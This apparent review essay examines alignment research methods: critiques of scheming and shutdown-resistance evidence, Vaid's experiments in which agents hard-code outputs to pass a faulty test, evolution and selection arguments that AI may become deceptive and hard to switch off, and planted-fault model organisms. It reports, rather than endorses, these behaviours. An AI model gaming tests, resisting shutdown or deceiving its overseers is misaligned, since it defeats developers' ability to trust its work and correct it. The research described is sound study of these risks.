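The sharpest criticism of construct validity in alignment research concerns "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared the evidence for scheming with attempts to teach apes language. They all worked at the UK AI Security Institute, so the criticism came from inside the field.

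In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar feats, and by 1978 many people expected to talk to apes soon. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between his chimp, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs. One 16-sign "sentence" of Nim's was just repeated requests for an orange, with no grammar. An ape that signs almost at random until food arrives would produce many strings like that, and perhaps an occasional "water bird". Funding for ape-language research collapsed after Terrace published his results.

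Summerfield and colleagues find four of the same faults in studies of scheming.

| Fault | Apes | AI systems | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on anecdotes | Washoe signs "water bird" | GPT-4 deceives a hired worker, but a researcher had suggested hiring one | Count how often the behaviour occurs |
| Poor comparisons | Nobody works out what random signing would look like | Researchers instruct a model to underperform, and it does | Add a condition that could support a duller explanation |
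| Unclear theory | Researchers expect to know language when they see it | Papers differ on whether obeying a harmful instruction counts as scheming | Define in advance what would count |
| Overinterpretation | Trainers read sentences into strings of signs | A model that can pick out transcripts of tests supposedly "knows" when it is being tested | Use mental terms only where the evidence supports them |

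Their best example concerns shutdown. In some experiments, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down. The model sometimes keeps working, and the researchers report that it resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to telling a model to recommend one dessert and then informing it that another is better. If the model wavers equally often in both cases, it may just handle conflicting instructions badly. If it wavers much more over shutdown, that is a reason to worry. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities if they test only the shutdown story.

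They try to answer likely objections. One is that chimps don't become more capable every few months, as AI systems do. They agree, and accept that researchers should sometimes publish early results quickly. Another is that scheming could be catastrophic, so people should act on weak evidence. They reply that the size of a danger shouldn't affect how we assess the evidence for it. That is right, but it doesn't settle what to do in the meantime. People can take precautions against scheming without claiming that it has been shown, just as a hospital can isolate a patient before the test result comes back.

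A third objection is that a model able to scheme is dangerous even if it schemes only when told to. They answer that an obedient model is less dangerous because you can tell it what to do, but this is less reassuring if a criminal is giving the orders.

Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that some papers avoid these faults, and they praise an Anthropic study for its control condition, though they object to its repeated claim that the model was "pretending". But they don't count how many papers have each fault, so readers have to trust that they chose fair examples.

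### An experiment on 20,000 agents

Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School has since run experiments that meet several of these demands. Social psychologists have hypothesized that people break rules more readily after seeing others break them with approval, and *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests this hypothesis on AI agents. Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments, writing down the design, analysis and predictions beforehand so that nobody could choose them to fit the results.

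Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code would fail. Suppose the task is to add two numbers and the faulty test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5. An agent can cheat by adding a line that returns 5 for those inputs. The instructions prohibited this and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task. These agents therefore had an easy, honest alternative to cheating, unlike the agents in some scheming experiments.

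Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat with the label "accepted", 94% did, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then changed one detail at a time to find the cause:

- Of 68 lone agents whose instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 cheated. Without the sentence and with no earlier work to see, only 4 of 68 team agents did.
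- Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.
- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.
- An honest teammate's warning cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the cheat had no label. In another experiment, 82% still cheated after a warning if the cheat had already been accepted.

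The theory of social norms predicts the acceptance effect, but some other results fit it less well. Cheating barely changed when the cheater recommended the cheat in the team chat, with 53 of 84 agents cheating compared with 54 without the recommendation. Most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". Vaid suggests a second explanation, that the shared record gave agents a method. No honest code could pass the faulty test, and the teammate's code showed agents how to pass it. Social influence may still add something, since all 84 agents copied a cheat presented as a teammate's work, while 72 of 84 copied the same cheat presented as their own earlier attempt.

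The 20,111 agents varied less than the same number of people would, because 16,129 of them were runs of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. A typical condition had 84 agents because Vaid ran 14 problems six times each. More runs give a more precise picture of how that model behaves on those problems, but little evidence about other models. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test all 84 times.

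The choice of problem also mattered. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Vaid's experiments show that cheating can spread between agents, but not how often it does so in ordinary work.

### Counterfeit boundary objects

Vaid defined cheating by what the code did, so a reader can check the label without deciding whether an agent meant to cheat. Other borrowed words are harder to check. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that psychological terms mislead the people who write rules for AI agents. A developmental psychologist on the paper's team noticed how much such terms assume.

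They call these terms "counterfeit boundary objects". Each group wrongly believes that the other means the same thing by them, whereas groups that share a true boundary object know that they use it differently.

"Values" is one of their examples. To a developmental psychologist, a person's values are part of who that person is and persist under pressure. An engineer may use the word for tendencies that a model acquired in training and that a different prompt could change. Suppose both approve a policy saying that a system "has strong safety values". The psychologist expects the system to resist a manipulative user, but the engineer means only that it behaved well in tests.

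"Trust" causes a similar problem. A manager who gives a good employee more responsibility is treating a year of good work as evidence of character. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that an AI agent's record justifies relying on it only under conditions like those in which it earned the record. Vaid's results support this, because a company that tested gpt-5.6-luna one agent at a time would have seen a 7% rate of cheating and might have badly underestimated how often a team would cheat. But people also behave differently in groups, which is where Vaid's hypothesis came from, so the difference between AI agents and human employees is one of degree.

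Lasser-Chere and colleagues propose replacement terms, such as "behavioral dispositions" for "values" and "performance-based reliability" for "trust". They admit that new terms can bring assumptions too, since "behavioral dispositions" comes from behaviourist psychology.

Lasser-Chere and colleagues describe their paper as a conceptual analysis, not an empirical study. They open with Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened users and declared love for a journalist in 2023. Microsoft wrote that long conversations could confuse the model, and limited their length. Lasser-Chere and colleagues think that describing the model as confused made some technical remedies harder to see. But they concede that the limits made sense either way, and that they can't show other words would have led to different engineering.

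They also offer no direct evidence that people misunderstand one another, which their definition requires. Researchers could easily collect some by asking engineers, lawyers and psychologists what a system with "safety values" should do in ten situations, and then asking each group to predict the others' answers. If the groups disagree, "values" is an ordinary boundary object when they predict one another's answers well and a counterfeit when they predict them badly.

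### When a psychological word is useful

The best defence of psychological words is that they sometimes help researchers predict behaviour. For Bing Chat, Lasser-Chere and colleagues would have preferred a phrase about outputs deviating from their expected statistical profile. That phrase is accurate, but it covers almost any failure and doesn't help predict what will cause the next one. The concept of a social norm led Vaid to expect that changing one label would change how often agents copied a cheat. It did, and the test didn't require deciding whether the agents felt any pressure to conform.

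Summerfield and colleagues also accept mental terms when evidence supports them. They would call a false answer deception only if the system also held accurate information. If a model gives a wrong answer under one instruction and reliably gives the right one under another, "deception" may be a fair description, provided nobody told it to answer wrongly. The word is then useful because it implies that changing the incentive could bring out the truth, which wouldn't work for an honest mistake.

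But evidence for one prediction doesn't support everything else a word suggests. We might expect an agent that follows group norms to be swayed by a teammate's recommendation, but Vaid found no sign of that.

The three checks on a borrowed idea are therefore easier to apply to psychologists' methods than to their words. A controlled experiment tests a claim that could turn out to be false. Random assignment requires few assumptions about what is being compared, so it works for AI agents as well as for people. Other assumptions need more care, because runs of one model are not independent in the way that different people are, and judges who cope with today's debaters may not cope with better ones. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tricks to use, so their experiment doesn't show what tricks a system might learn if its developer trained it to win.

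The claim that "the model has good values" fails the first check until someone says what the model will do, and under what pressure. A researcher who borrows the idea of a control group from psychology has to set one up, and reviewers can see if it is missing. Borrowing a word takes no such work, and the word can outlast the theory behind it, as "channel capacity" did in psychology after Miller applied it to listeners.

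## What biologists bring to alignment: evolution, selection and model organisms

Many alignment researchers look to evolution, which produced human intelligence without a designer, to explain how a model comes to have good or bad values. They have also borrowed biologists' account of natural selection and the term "model organism". Biologists did some of this alignment work, but less than its vocabulary suggests.

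### What people want and what evolution selected for

Natural selection favours genes that get more copies of themselves into later generations. Biologists call an individual's success at this, including through relatives who share its genes, inclusive genetic fitness. Few people try to maximise it. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because they enjoyed it, which often led to children. When people became clever enough to work out what would spread their genes, they invented contraception rather than making that their goal.

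*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* sets out the usual conclusion that "alignment doesn't happen by default", because evolution is the only process known to have created general intelligence, and humans did not pursue what it selected for.

The argument is more persuasive with an account of how training could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer rewards an AI assistant for solving users' problems, and during training, users thank it whenever it succeeds and never otherwise. A system that aims to solve problems and one that aims to be thanked will earn the same reward, so the reward can't distinguish them. They will behave differently only if it later becomes possible to be thanked for a problem that is still unsolved. OpenAI's boat went in circles because its designers had rewarded the wrong thing, but this assistant can learn the wrong goal even though the reward is right. Greater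 ability may make this worse, because a more capable system can find more ways to be thanked without solving the problem.

Human evolution is weaker evidence of how bad the result would be. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* separates two claims that people often confuse. The first is that people regularly give up some fitness for other things, which is hard to deny. The second is that the future would not be particularly good if AI systems valued goodness only the way people value fitness, and this claim needs its own argument.

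*Are humans misaligned with evolution?* includes one contributor's argument that humanity is an excellent example of successful alignment, because our species has done so well by evolution's measure. But the size of our population doesn't show what we are aiming at. A drive that reliably produced children for 100,000 years can stop doing so once people can satisfy it without having any.

### Genomes and gradients

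Most modern AI systems learn by gradient training. A computer works out how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, would affect the model's score, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve that score. Natural selection doesn't adjust brains this way. Animals learn throughout their lives, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. Their offspring inherit a genome, which shapes their brains and drives but can't specify everything they will come to want.

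Quintin Pope makes this objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He was arguing mainly against the prediction that AI capabilities will leap ahead as human civilisation did, but the objection also applies to goals. If people's aims differ from fitness because selection could shape those aims only through the genome, a training method that adjusts a model's weights directly may not have the same problem.

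The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank gives a more exact version of the difference. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that natural selection and gradient training fit one formula:

Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ* stands for an animal's traits or a model's weights, *f* is the push towards better performance, *M* rescales that push, *b* covers influences such as momentum, and *ξ* is random noise. So the two processes have something in common, but Frank also distinguishes heritable from nonheritable learning. When learning is nonheritable, only the starting settings pass to the next generation, and the population evolves to learn better. When it is heritable, the next generation starts from what the last one learned. Gradient training is closer to heritable learning, because each step starts from the weights the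 previous step produced. Frank's formula divides up change and is not an empirical hypothesis, so we can't use it to tell whether a system will end up with the wrong goals.

A different objection, made in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, is that evolution keeps changing what it selects for. Thick fur, for example, helps in an ice age but hinders afterwards. Someone training a system to classify pictures rewards the same thing throughout, so the system should be more likely than an evolved organism to do what it was selected to do. This argument is good for picture classifiers but weaker for agents that train against one another, because what earns a reward then depends on what the other agents have learned.

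*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* defends the analogy against Pope. It argues that if we ignored every past case that worked by a known mechanism AI lacks, we would have to reject most arguments from past cases. That may be so, but a difference in mechanism still matters when it explains the result.

A better reply is that direct adjustment doesn't help with the assistant that wants to be thanked, because gradient training improves the score and both goals give the same score. Pope's objection therefore makes human evolution weaker evidence of how likely the problem is, but it doesn't remove the problem.

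*The evolution argument sucks* suggests that a closer comparison is a person's lifetime, in which the brain's reward circuits do the training and the values the person learns are the result. It adds that experiments on language models would be better than any analogy. To test Pope's explanation on a smaller scale, researchers could reward simple agents for reaching a maze exit that is always green. They would breed one group by selecting only starting settings and discarding what each agent learns, and train another directly by gradient descent until it scores equally well. Then they would move the green paint away from the exit. If Pope is right about the genome's role, the bred agents should follow the paint much more often than the directly trained ones. If both groups follow it equally often, his explanation is wrong, at least for agents like these.

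The evolution argument has trouble with the first of the three checks on a borrowed idea, because nothing could refute the statement that training *may* produce unintended goals. A claim about when training produces them is easier to check, since the maze experiment could refute it.

### Selection among AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies natural selection to the models themselves. It uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI agents can meet these conditions without DNA, because agents differ, developers build new ones from old ones, and other developers imitate successful designs. Hendrycks expects competing companies to adopt whichever agents work best, and expects these agents to be increasingly deceptive and hard to switch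 off. He calls such agents selfish, meaning only that they spread their own information at others' expense, as a cuckoo does by leaving its egg in another bird's nest.

Hendrycks appeals to an equation by George Price, which Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes in this form:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

The left side is the change in the average of a trait *z* from parents to offspring. A parent's relative fitness *w* is its contribution to the next generation divided by the average contribution. The covariance measures selection and is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term, transmission, measures how offspring differ from their own parents.

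Suppose three chatbots differ in how often they agree with users' false claims. Users like agreement, so developers build more successors from the chatbots that agree more often, but they also train each successor to agree with false claims less often than its parent.

| Chatbot | False claims it agrees with | Successors | Relative fitness | False claims its successors agree with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
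| A | 30% | 1 | 0.5 | 15% |
| B | 60% | 2 | 1 | 45% |
| C | 90% | 3 | 1.5 | 75% |

The chatbots' average flattery rate is 60%. Weighted by fitness, it is 70%, so selection adds 10 points. Transmission subtracts 15 points because the developers correct the flattery, and the six successors average 55%. Flattery therefore declines even though selection favours it. If the developers stopped correcting it, the average would rise to 70%.

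Gardner, a biologist, stresses that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing on its own. Researchers can't use it to show that AI systems will become selfish, but they can use it to decide what to measure. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020), Daniel Nettle illustrates why they need to measure both terms. He simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, and songs became simpler in three different situations. In one, learners preferred singers with simple songs. In another, they chose singers at random but forgot some details. In the last, they preferred complicated songs but forgot so much that the songs became simpler anyway. The trends looked almost identical, although only one came from selection for simplicity.

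Nettle says biologists can usually ignore transmission, because DNA copies itself faithfully and mutations are random with respect to what would be useful. But AI developers change their models on purpose, so a trend among models is weak evidence of selection.

### Heredity and fitness in a deployed model

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, looked for heredity in 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They traced family trees through fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and compared the models' tags and documentation. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did.

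But two models with the same parent were, on average, more alike than a parent and its child. Random mutation would normally make siblings less alike than that, because two sets of changes separate them and only one separates a child from its parent. Developers seem to make similar changes independently, such as dropping support for languages other than English. These findings are good evidence that transmission matters, but only for descriptions of models, and a developer can change a licence tag without affecting what the model does. To measure how heritable flattery is, researchers would have to test the behaviour of parents and their descendants.

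Fitness is also hard to define. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) mentions that developers and users may discard agents that perform badly after release. We could measure a model's fitness by counting its users, its running copies or the models that developers build from it, and get different answers. A company's chatbot might have 100 million users but no descendants, because the company trains its replacement from scratch. A small free model might have few users, yet developers could have built thousands of models from it. Researchers need to choose one measure before they look at the results, or they can call almost any successful trait "fit".

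### Breeding or running wild

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They point out that dog breeding meets them too and has produced many meek, obedient dogs. In their view, Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include breeding, but his conclusions depend on selection without a breeder. They consider today's AI systems domesticated, because people control which ones get developed and released. Domestication doesn't make these systems safe, since people also breed fighting dogs. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that systems copying themselves and competing without human supervision would be very dangerous.

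Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish similar "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios, but are less confident that the breeders will stay in control. Developers select for cognitive ability, which could also help a system deceive people and escape, whereas breeding cows for more milk doesn't make them better at escaping. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary of the paper, *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, describes a further risk, that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Manipulation doesn't require high intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any.

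Boudry answered that the danger was not as close as claimed. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and so may miss rare failures. Suppose a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, but a million uses a day would produce about ten failures a day. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that breeders judged dogs by their behaviour for millennia. This is true, but an AI system can be used in a million houses at once, so a rare flaw in it can reach many more people than a dangerous dog can.

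Boudry also says that whether a deployed model propagates doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. That seems too strong. If a chatbot gets high ratings by misleading its users, its developer has a reason to build the next version from it and may unknowingly select for deception.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, sometimes by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution. The prediction that selection will favour selfish systems passes the first check because it could turn out to be false, but no one in the debate has measured whether selfish systems leave more descendants. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a reproducible way to assess when a system can evolve, so that regulators know when to step in.

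### Fruit flies, sick mice and faulty models

Geneticists study fruit flies partly because flies breed quickly and share many genes with other animals. These animals share ancestors with flies, so geneticists have some reason to expect a mechanism found in flies to exist in them too, though they still have to check. A mouse that researchers have given a disease is a riskier stand-in, because its symptoms may match a patient's but have a different cause. Researchers therefore also ask whether the disease arises in a similar way in mice and people, and whether treatments that work in the mouse work in people, which they often don't.

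A model organism in alignment is more like a mouse given a disease than a fruit fly, because researchers give it its fault on purpose. The great advantage is that they know what the fault is and can check whether a tool finds it. Making one can also be easy. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes training models to flatter using about 20 examples, with ten passes through them for the smaller models. However, a chatbot that learned to flatter from many people's ratings may work differently inside, even if it behaves similarly.

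Some model organisms have shown faults that their training data did not directly teach. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models trained on narrow sets of bad advice about medicine, finance and sport. Each model answered 168 prompts outside those subjects eight times, and the answers were misaligned 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Gradient training can evidently have effects well beyond its subject. This gives some support to the evolution argument's conclusion without relying on evolution. But the advice in the training data was bad, so the result doesn't show what happens when developers reward the right thing.

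A tool that can find a planted fault may not be able to find a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 model organisms and found that narrow training leaves obvious marks in a model's internal activity. A tool might succeed by detecting those marks, which a fault from ordinary training might not leave.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method matters. They used seven methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One tool, an AI model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time. The researchers then trained new models on the first models' answers. The new models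 showed the quirks about as often as the first ones, but the tool identified the quirk only 16.3% of the time.

Mixing in unrelated training data, which should have made the organisms more realistic, had no consistent effect on this tool. The quirk became harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two and stayed about the same in four. The tools generally did best when they could compare an organism with the original model, but an auditor of a leading commercial model often has no faultless version to compare it with. Szablewski and colleagues conclude that their results cast "substantial doubt" on current organisms as stand-ins. They used models with only about a billion parameters, and they recommend repeating the work with larger models and more serious faults.

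Narrow training can also make a fault harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe an organism trained to answer only "yes" or "no" about whether to buy a car. When asked to explain its decision, it gave no reason. They also re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms with the logit lens, a tool that translates internal activity into likely words. The tool tended to work better on organisms that had kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. A badly made organism can therefore lead researchers to overrate one tool and underrate another.

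Wang and colleagues propose that a model organism should show its fault reliably, keep its general abilities and otherwise behave much like the original model. All 11 earlier papers they list reported how often the fault appeared, but only four reported general knowledge, and none fully measured whether the organism could still hold an ordinary conversation. A biologist would similarly want to know whether a mutant mouse was ill in some unrelated way before using it to test a drug.

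These are useful standards, but a model can meet them and still differ from one that developed its fault naturally. Both 2026 studies compared organisms only with other organisms. A closer equivalent of testing on people a drug that worked in mice would be to test whether the tools that did best on organisms could also find a fault that researchers had found in an ordinary model by other means. Model organisms still do better on the three checks than the other two imports. The claim that planted faults can stand in for natural ones is testable, and researchers have found that several of its assumptions don't hold.

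### How much of this biologists did

Machine-learning researchers carried out these studies of model organisms. They took the name from biology, then ran into some of the same problems that biologists have with mouse models of disease. The evolution argument also developed mostly on alignment forums. An exception is *Genes did misalignment first*, written by someone with a doctorate in evolutionary biology. It compares a part of a model that might protect itself from training with genes that spread at the expense of the rest of the organism. This comparison could be more useful than the usual one, because biologists know a lot about how organisms keep such genes in check. For example, the two copies of a gene usually have an equal chance of getting into an egg or sperm. Researchers could look for training methods that do something similar.

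Biologists have been most active in the debate about selection among AI systems. The evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry wrote with the AI researcher Luc Steels. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes work by Paul Rainey and a colleague on whether people and AI could one day form a single evolutionary individual, much as two microbes once merged into the ancestor of complex cells. The institute calls the idea speculative.

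Biologists have mostly contributed theory and warnings so far, but they also have long experience of measuring selection in wild populations. Laufer and colleagues have traced the family trees of a very large number of models. If someone tested how often the models in a few of those families flatter or deceive, a biologist with that experience could estimate both terms of Price's equation.

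## How alignment recruits and keeps outsiders

A biologist who wanted to measure selection among chatbots would need a salary and a machine learning researcher to work with. Several programmes now offer both to researchers from other disciplines, usually for three months to two years.

### A summer with a mentor

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is the programme most clearly aimed at outsiders. Since 2022 it has paired researchers who study natural or social systems with mentors who work on alignment. The organisation now calls itself Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship is still called PIBBSS.

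In the first summer of the PIBBSS fellowship, 20 fellows worked for 12 weeks on $3,000 a month, after a six-week reading group on AI risk. About five came from philosophy, four from brain and cognitive science, four from physics and complex systems, three from biology and two from economics. The organisers, assessing their own programme, judged that between 6 and 10 fellows had made interesting progress and that the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12. They were frank that fellows had written too little that other people could read. They partly blamed academic incentives, which led fellows to aim for a finished paper when a quick forum post would have let alignment researchers criticise the idea sooner. The fellows had reason to prefer papers, since a university hiring a biologist will count them and probably ignore forum posts.

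Nora and Dusan, who ran the second summer in 2023, asked for three written reports and brought all 18 fellows to Prague for six weeks. They thought the research was much better, but the fellows also had about three years' more research experience on average, so it is hard to say how much the new format helped. One of them, the law professor Gabriel Weil, moved into alignment and published a paper on using liability law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Another fellow learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" to AI models and that some may not be useful there at all, which is a valuable result that few journals would publish.

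By 2024 the fellows were more senior and worked more on current machine learning systems. PIBBSS lists 12 of them, including Matthew Clarke, who moved from biomedical research to studying the internal features of language models. The organisers said they wanted a better balance of research directions the next year. They had struggled from the start to attract legal and political theorists, and the 2023 projects were mostly about natural systems. The programme has therefore given less attention to the "social systems" in its name than to the biological ones.

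The terms have changed little. PrincInt offered $4,000 a month and help with housing in London for the summer of 2026. PIBBSS offered about 20 researchers $3,000 a month and accommodation for a winter group in Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027, and mainly sought people who had doctorates or were working towards them. In its advertisement for the Cape Town group, PIBBSS reports more than 73 alumni and says some went to Anthropic, Google, the UK AI Security Institute or universities, but organizations naturally choose their best outcomes for advertisements.

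*Where do AI safety fellows go* examines the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had taken part in nine fellowships, 31 of them in PIBBSS. About 80% still worked in AI safety. However, the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention an AI safety fellowship. In the worst case, where everyone missing had left, the true figure would be between 27% and 40%. The 80% also isn't broken down by discipline, so we can't tell whether economists and biologists leave much sooner than computer scientists.

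### Grants that let people stay put

The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), pays researchers where they already work, whereas fellows usually have to leave home for a few months. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* puts the grants at between £50,000 and £1 million. They total £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in this area, was spending roughly $12 million a year on technical alignment.

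Most projects last six months to two years, with one year as the default. UK AISI's *How to apply* says that shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposal with a "research sponsor", and that a separate panel then judges it. The sponsor can catch a bad assumption before an economist, for example, spends a year building on it, though four weeks is too short for anyone to become fluent in a new field.

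UK AISI's *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025) also restates some alignment problems in economists' terms. One of them starts from a theorem about an employer who doesn't know everything an employee might do. Under certain assumptions, the employer's best contract pays the employee a fixed share of the results. The Alignment Project points out that the theorem assumes no action can severely harm the employer, as sabotage would. Nobody can assume this about a powerful AI system, so the Alignment Project asks economists what the best arrangement is without that assumption. It also reminds them before they start that training can change an AI system's aims, the difficulty that weakened the principal-agent analogy.

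Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how information and rules shape behaviour, won one of the grants with their colleagues. They plan to study, among other things, what an AI system should remember and forget. The call had cited two of their papers, so it reached the specialists it was written for, but the citations also suggest that AISI already knew their work. Other funders have supported people already working between the fields. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave $233,264 to Ariel Procaccia, the voting theorist who co-wrote the work on axioms for reward models, to study how to align AI systems with groups of people.

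It is too early to know what the 60 projects will produce, or whether their members will stay in the field. The UK government's February 2026 announcement of the grants, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, promised a second round. AISI later said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. Unlike a professor, a young researcher whose contract is ending may have to take a job in another field rather than wait for the next round.

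### Company posts and workshops

Companies can pay far more. ICT Frame's *Anthropic Launches 2026 Fellows Program* describes a four-month, full-time fellowship worth over $15,000 a month, around four or five times what PIBBSS offers. Applicants don't need a doctorate. Anthropic treats AI research as an empirical science, which probably suits an experimental psychologist better than a political theorist. Some people also move between companies and government, such as Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the 2019 call for social scientists while at OpenAI and later became AISI's chief scientist. There seems to be no public count of how many social scientists the companies employ or how long they stay.

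Workshops are the cheapest way to bring outsiders into alignment, and the most similar to the Macy meetings. In 2016 the ethicist Wendell Wallach brought computer scientists, philosophers and social scientists to the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, for two meetings. *Silo Busting in AI Research* (Davey, 2016) reports that Wallach noticed philosophers and social scientists tended to exaggerate the difficulty of aligning AI with human values, while computer scientists underestimated it. He suspected that the most valuable results would be hard to quantify.

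*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) came out of a two-day workshop in September 2025, where 70 people, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences, worked in mixed groups. The paper argues that developers should train AI systems on how a collaboration goes over time, because people's trust in an assistant rises and falls as they use it. It also defines a person and a system as complementary only if they do better together than either would alone. If a doctor diagnoses 80% of cases correctly, a system 90% and the pair 88%, they fail this test, even though the doctor does better with the system than without it.

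The participants' most common complaint was that there is too little theory of how people and AI systems work together. The paper has seven authors, six of them from Carnegie Mellon University, so most of the 70 participants contributed ideas without becoming authors. This may be a sensible way to write a paper, but it leaves participants from other fields, such as anthropologists, with little to show their employers.

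### Who writes papers with whom

The largest study of separation compares two groups that both want AI systems to do less harm. AI safety researchers focus on unreliable or uncontrollable systems and catastrophic risks, and AI ethics researchers on fairness, accountability and harms already happening. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They classified papers with only safety keywords as safety, those with only ethics keywords as ethics, and the rest as mixed.

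Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, either safety or ethics. The separate percentages for the two groups imply that, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between safety researchers, 36 were between ethics researchers and 17 were between the two groups. If the same people had chosen partners at random, only about 51 of every 100 collaborations would have stayed within a group.

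This arithmetic works only if every author belongs to one side, but 51% of these authors had a mixed record. The analysis must therefore have left them out of this figure or assigned them to a side, and either choice could hide some of the contact between the sides. However, an author with ten safety papers needs only one about fairness to count as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also found that a chain of up to five co-authorships linked 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random. The gap is real but moderate. Their claim that contact depends on a few well-connected people is less convincing. The top 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the groups, but they were on 52.9% even with shuffled labels. Much of this concentration would appear in any network where a few people have many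 co-authors.

The study left out preprints, although a lot of alignment research first appears as preprints. It also compares research topics rather than disciplines. Many of the researchers on both sides are presumably computer scientists, so closing this gap might bring in few economists or psychologists.

### What crossing over costs

McKinlay and colleagues call translation between fields the main barrier to cooperation. In one of their examples, neuropsychologists know a great deal about how people make decisions but have no accurate formal model that an engineer could build into a machine. Their conclusion rests on remarks in a few papers, and one person did all the coding, so it doesn't measure why collaborations fail. But PIBBSS ran into the same problem independently. Its organisers found that turning ideas from evolutionary biology into proposals for training AI systems required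 new concepts and more knowledge of machine learning than the fellows had. *List of fields/questions for interdisciplinary AI alignment research* similarly says that alignment researchers can't use political thought until someone formalises it.

Being a good translator may also hurt a researcher's career. A 2016 study by Lindell Bromham and colleagues of more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council found that the further apart a proposal's fields were, the less likely it was to win funding. Weaker proposals might explain part of this, because the researchers could not judge quality separately from the reviewers' decisions. In 2017 Erin Leahey and colleagues followed nearly 900 scientists and found that those who did more interdisciplinary work published fewer papers but received more citations. Young scientists may come up for promotion before those citations can make up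 for having fewer papers.

Citations alone look more encouraging. Truc and colleagues found that in 2018 about 43% of the references in economics and 45% in psychology were to work outside the discipline. But citing an outsider is much easier than hiring one. The Alignment Project's criteria encourage collaboration across disciplines, which may offset some of the disadvantage when people apply for grants, but they can't change how an economics department decides on promotions.

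### How psychologists' findings got into economics

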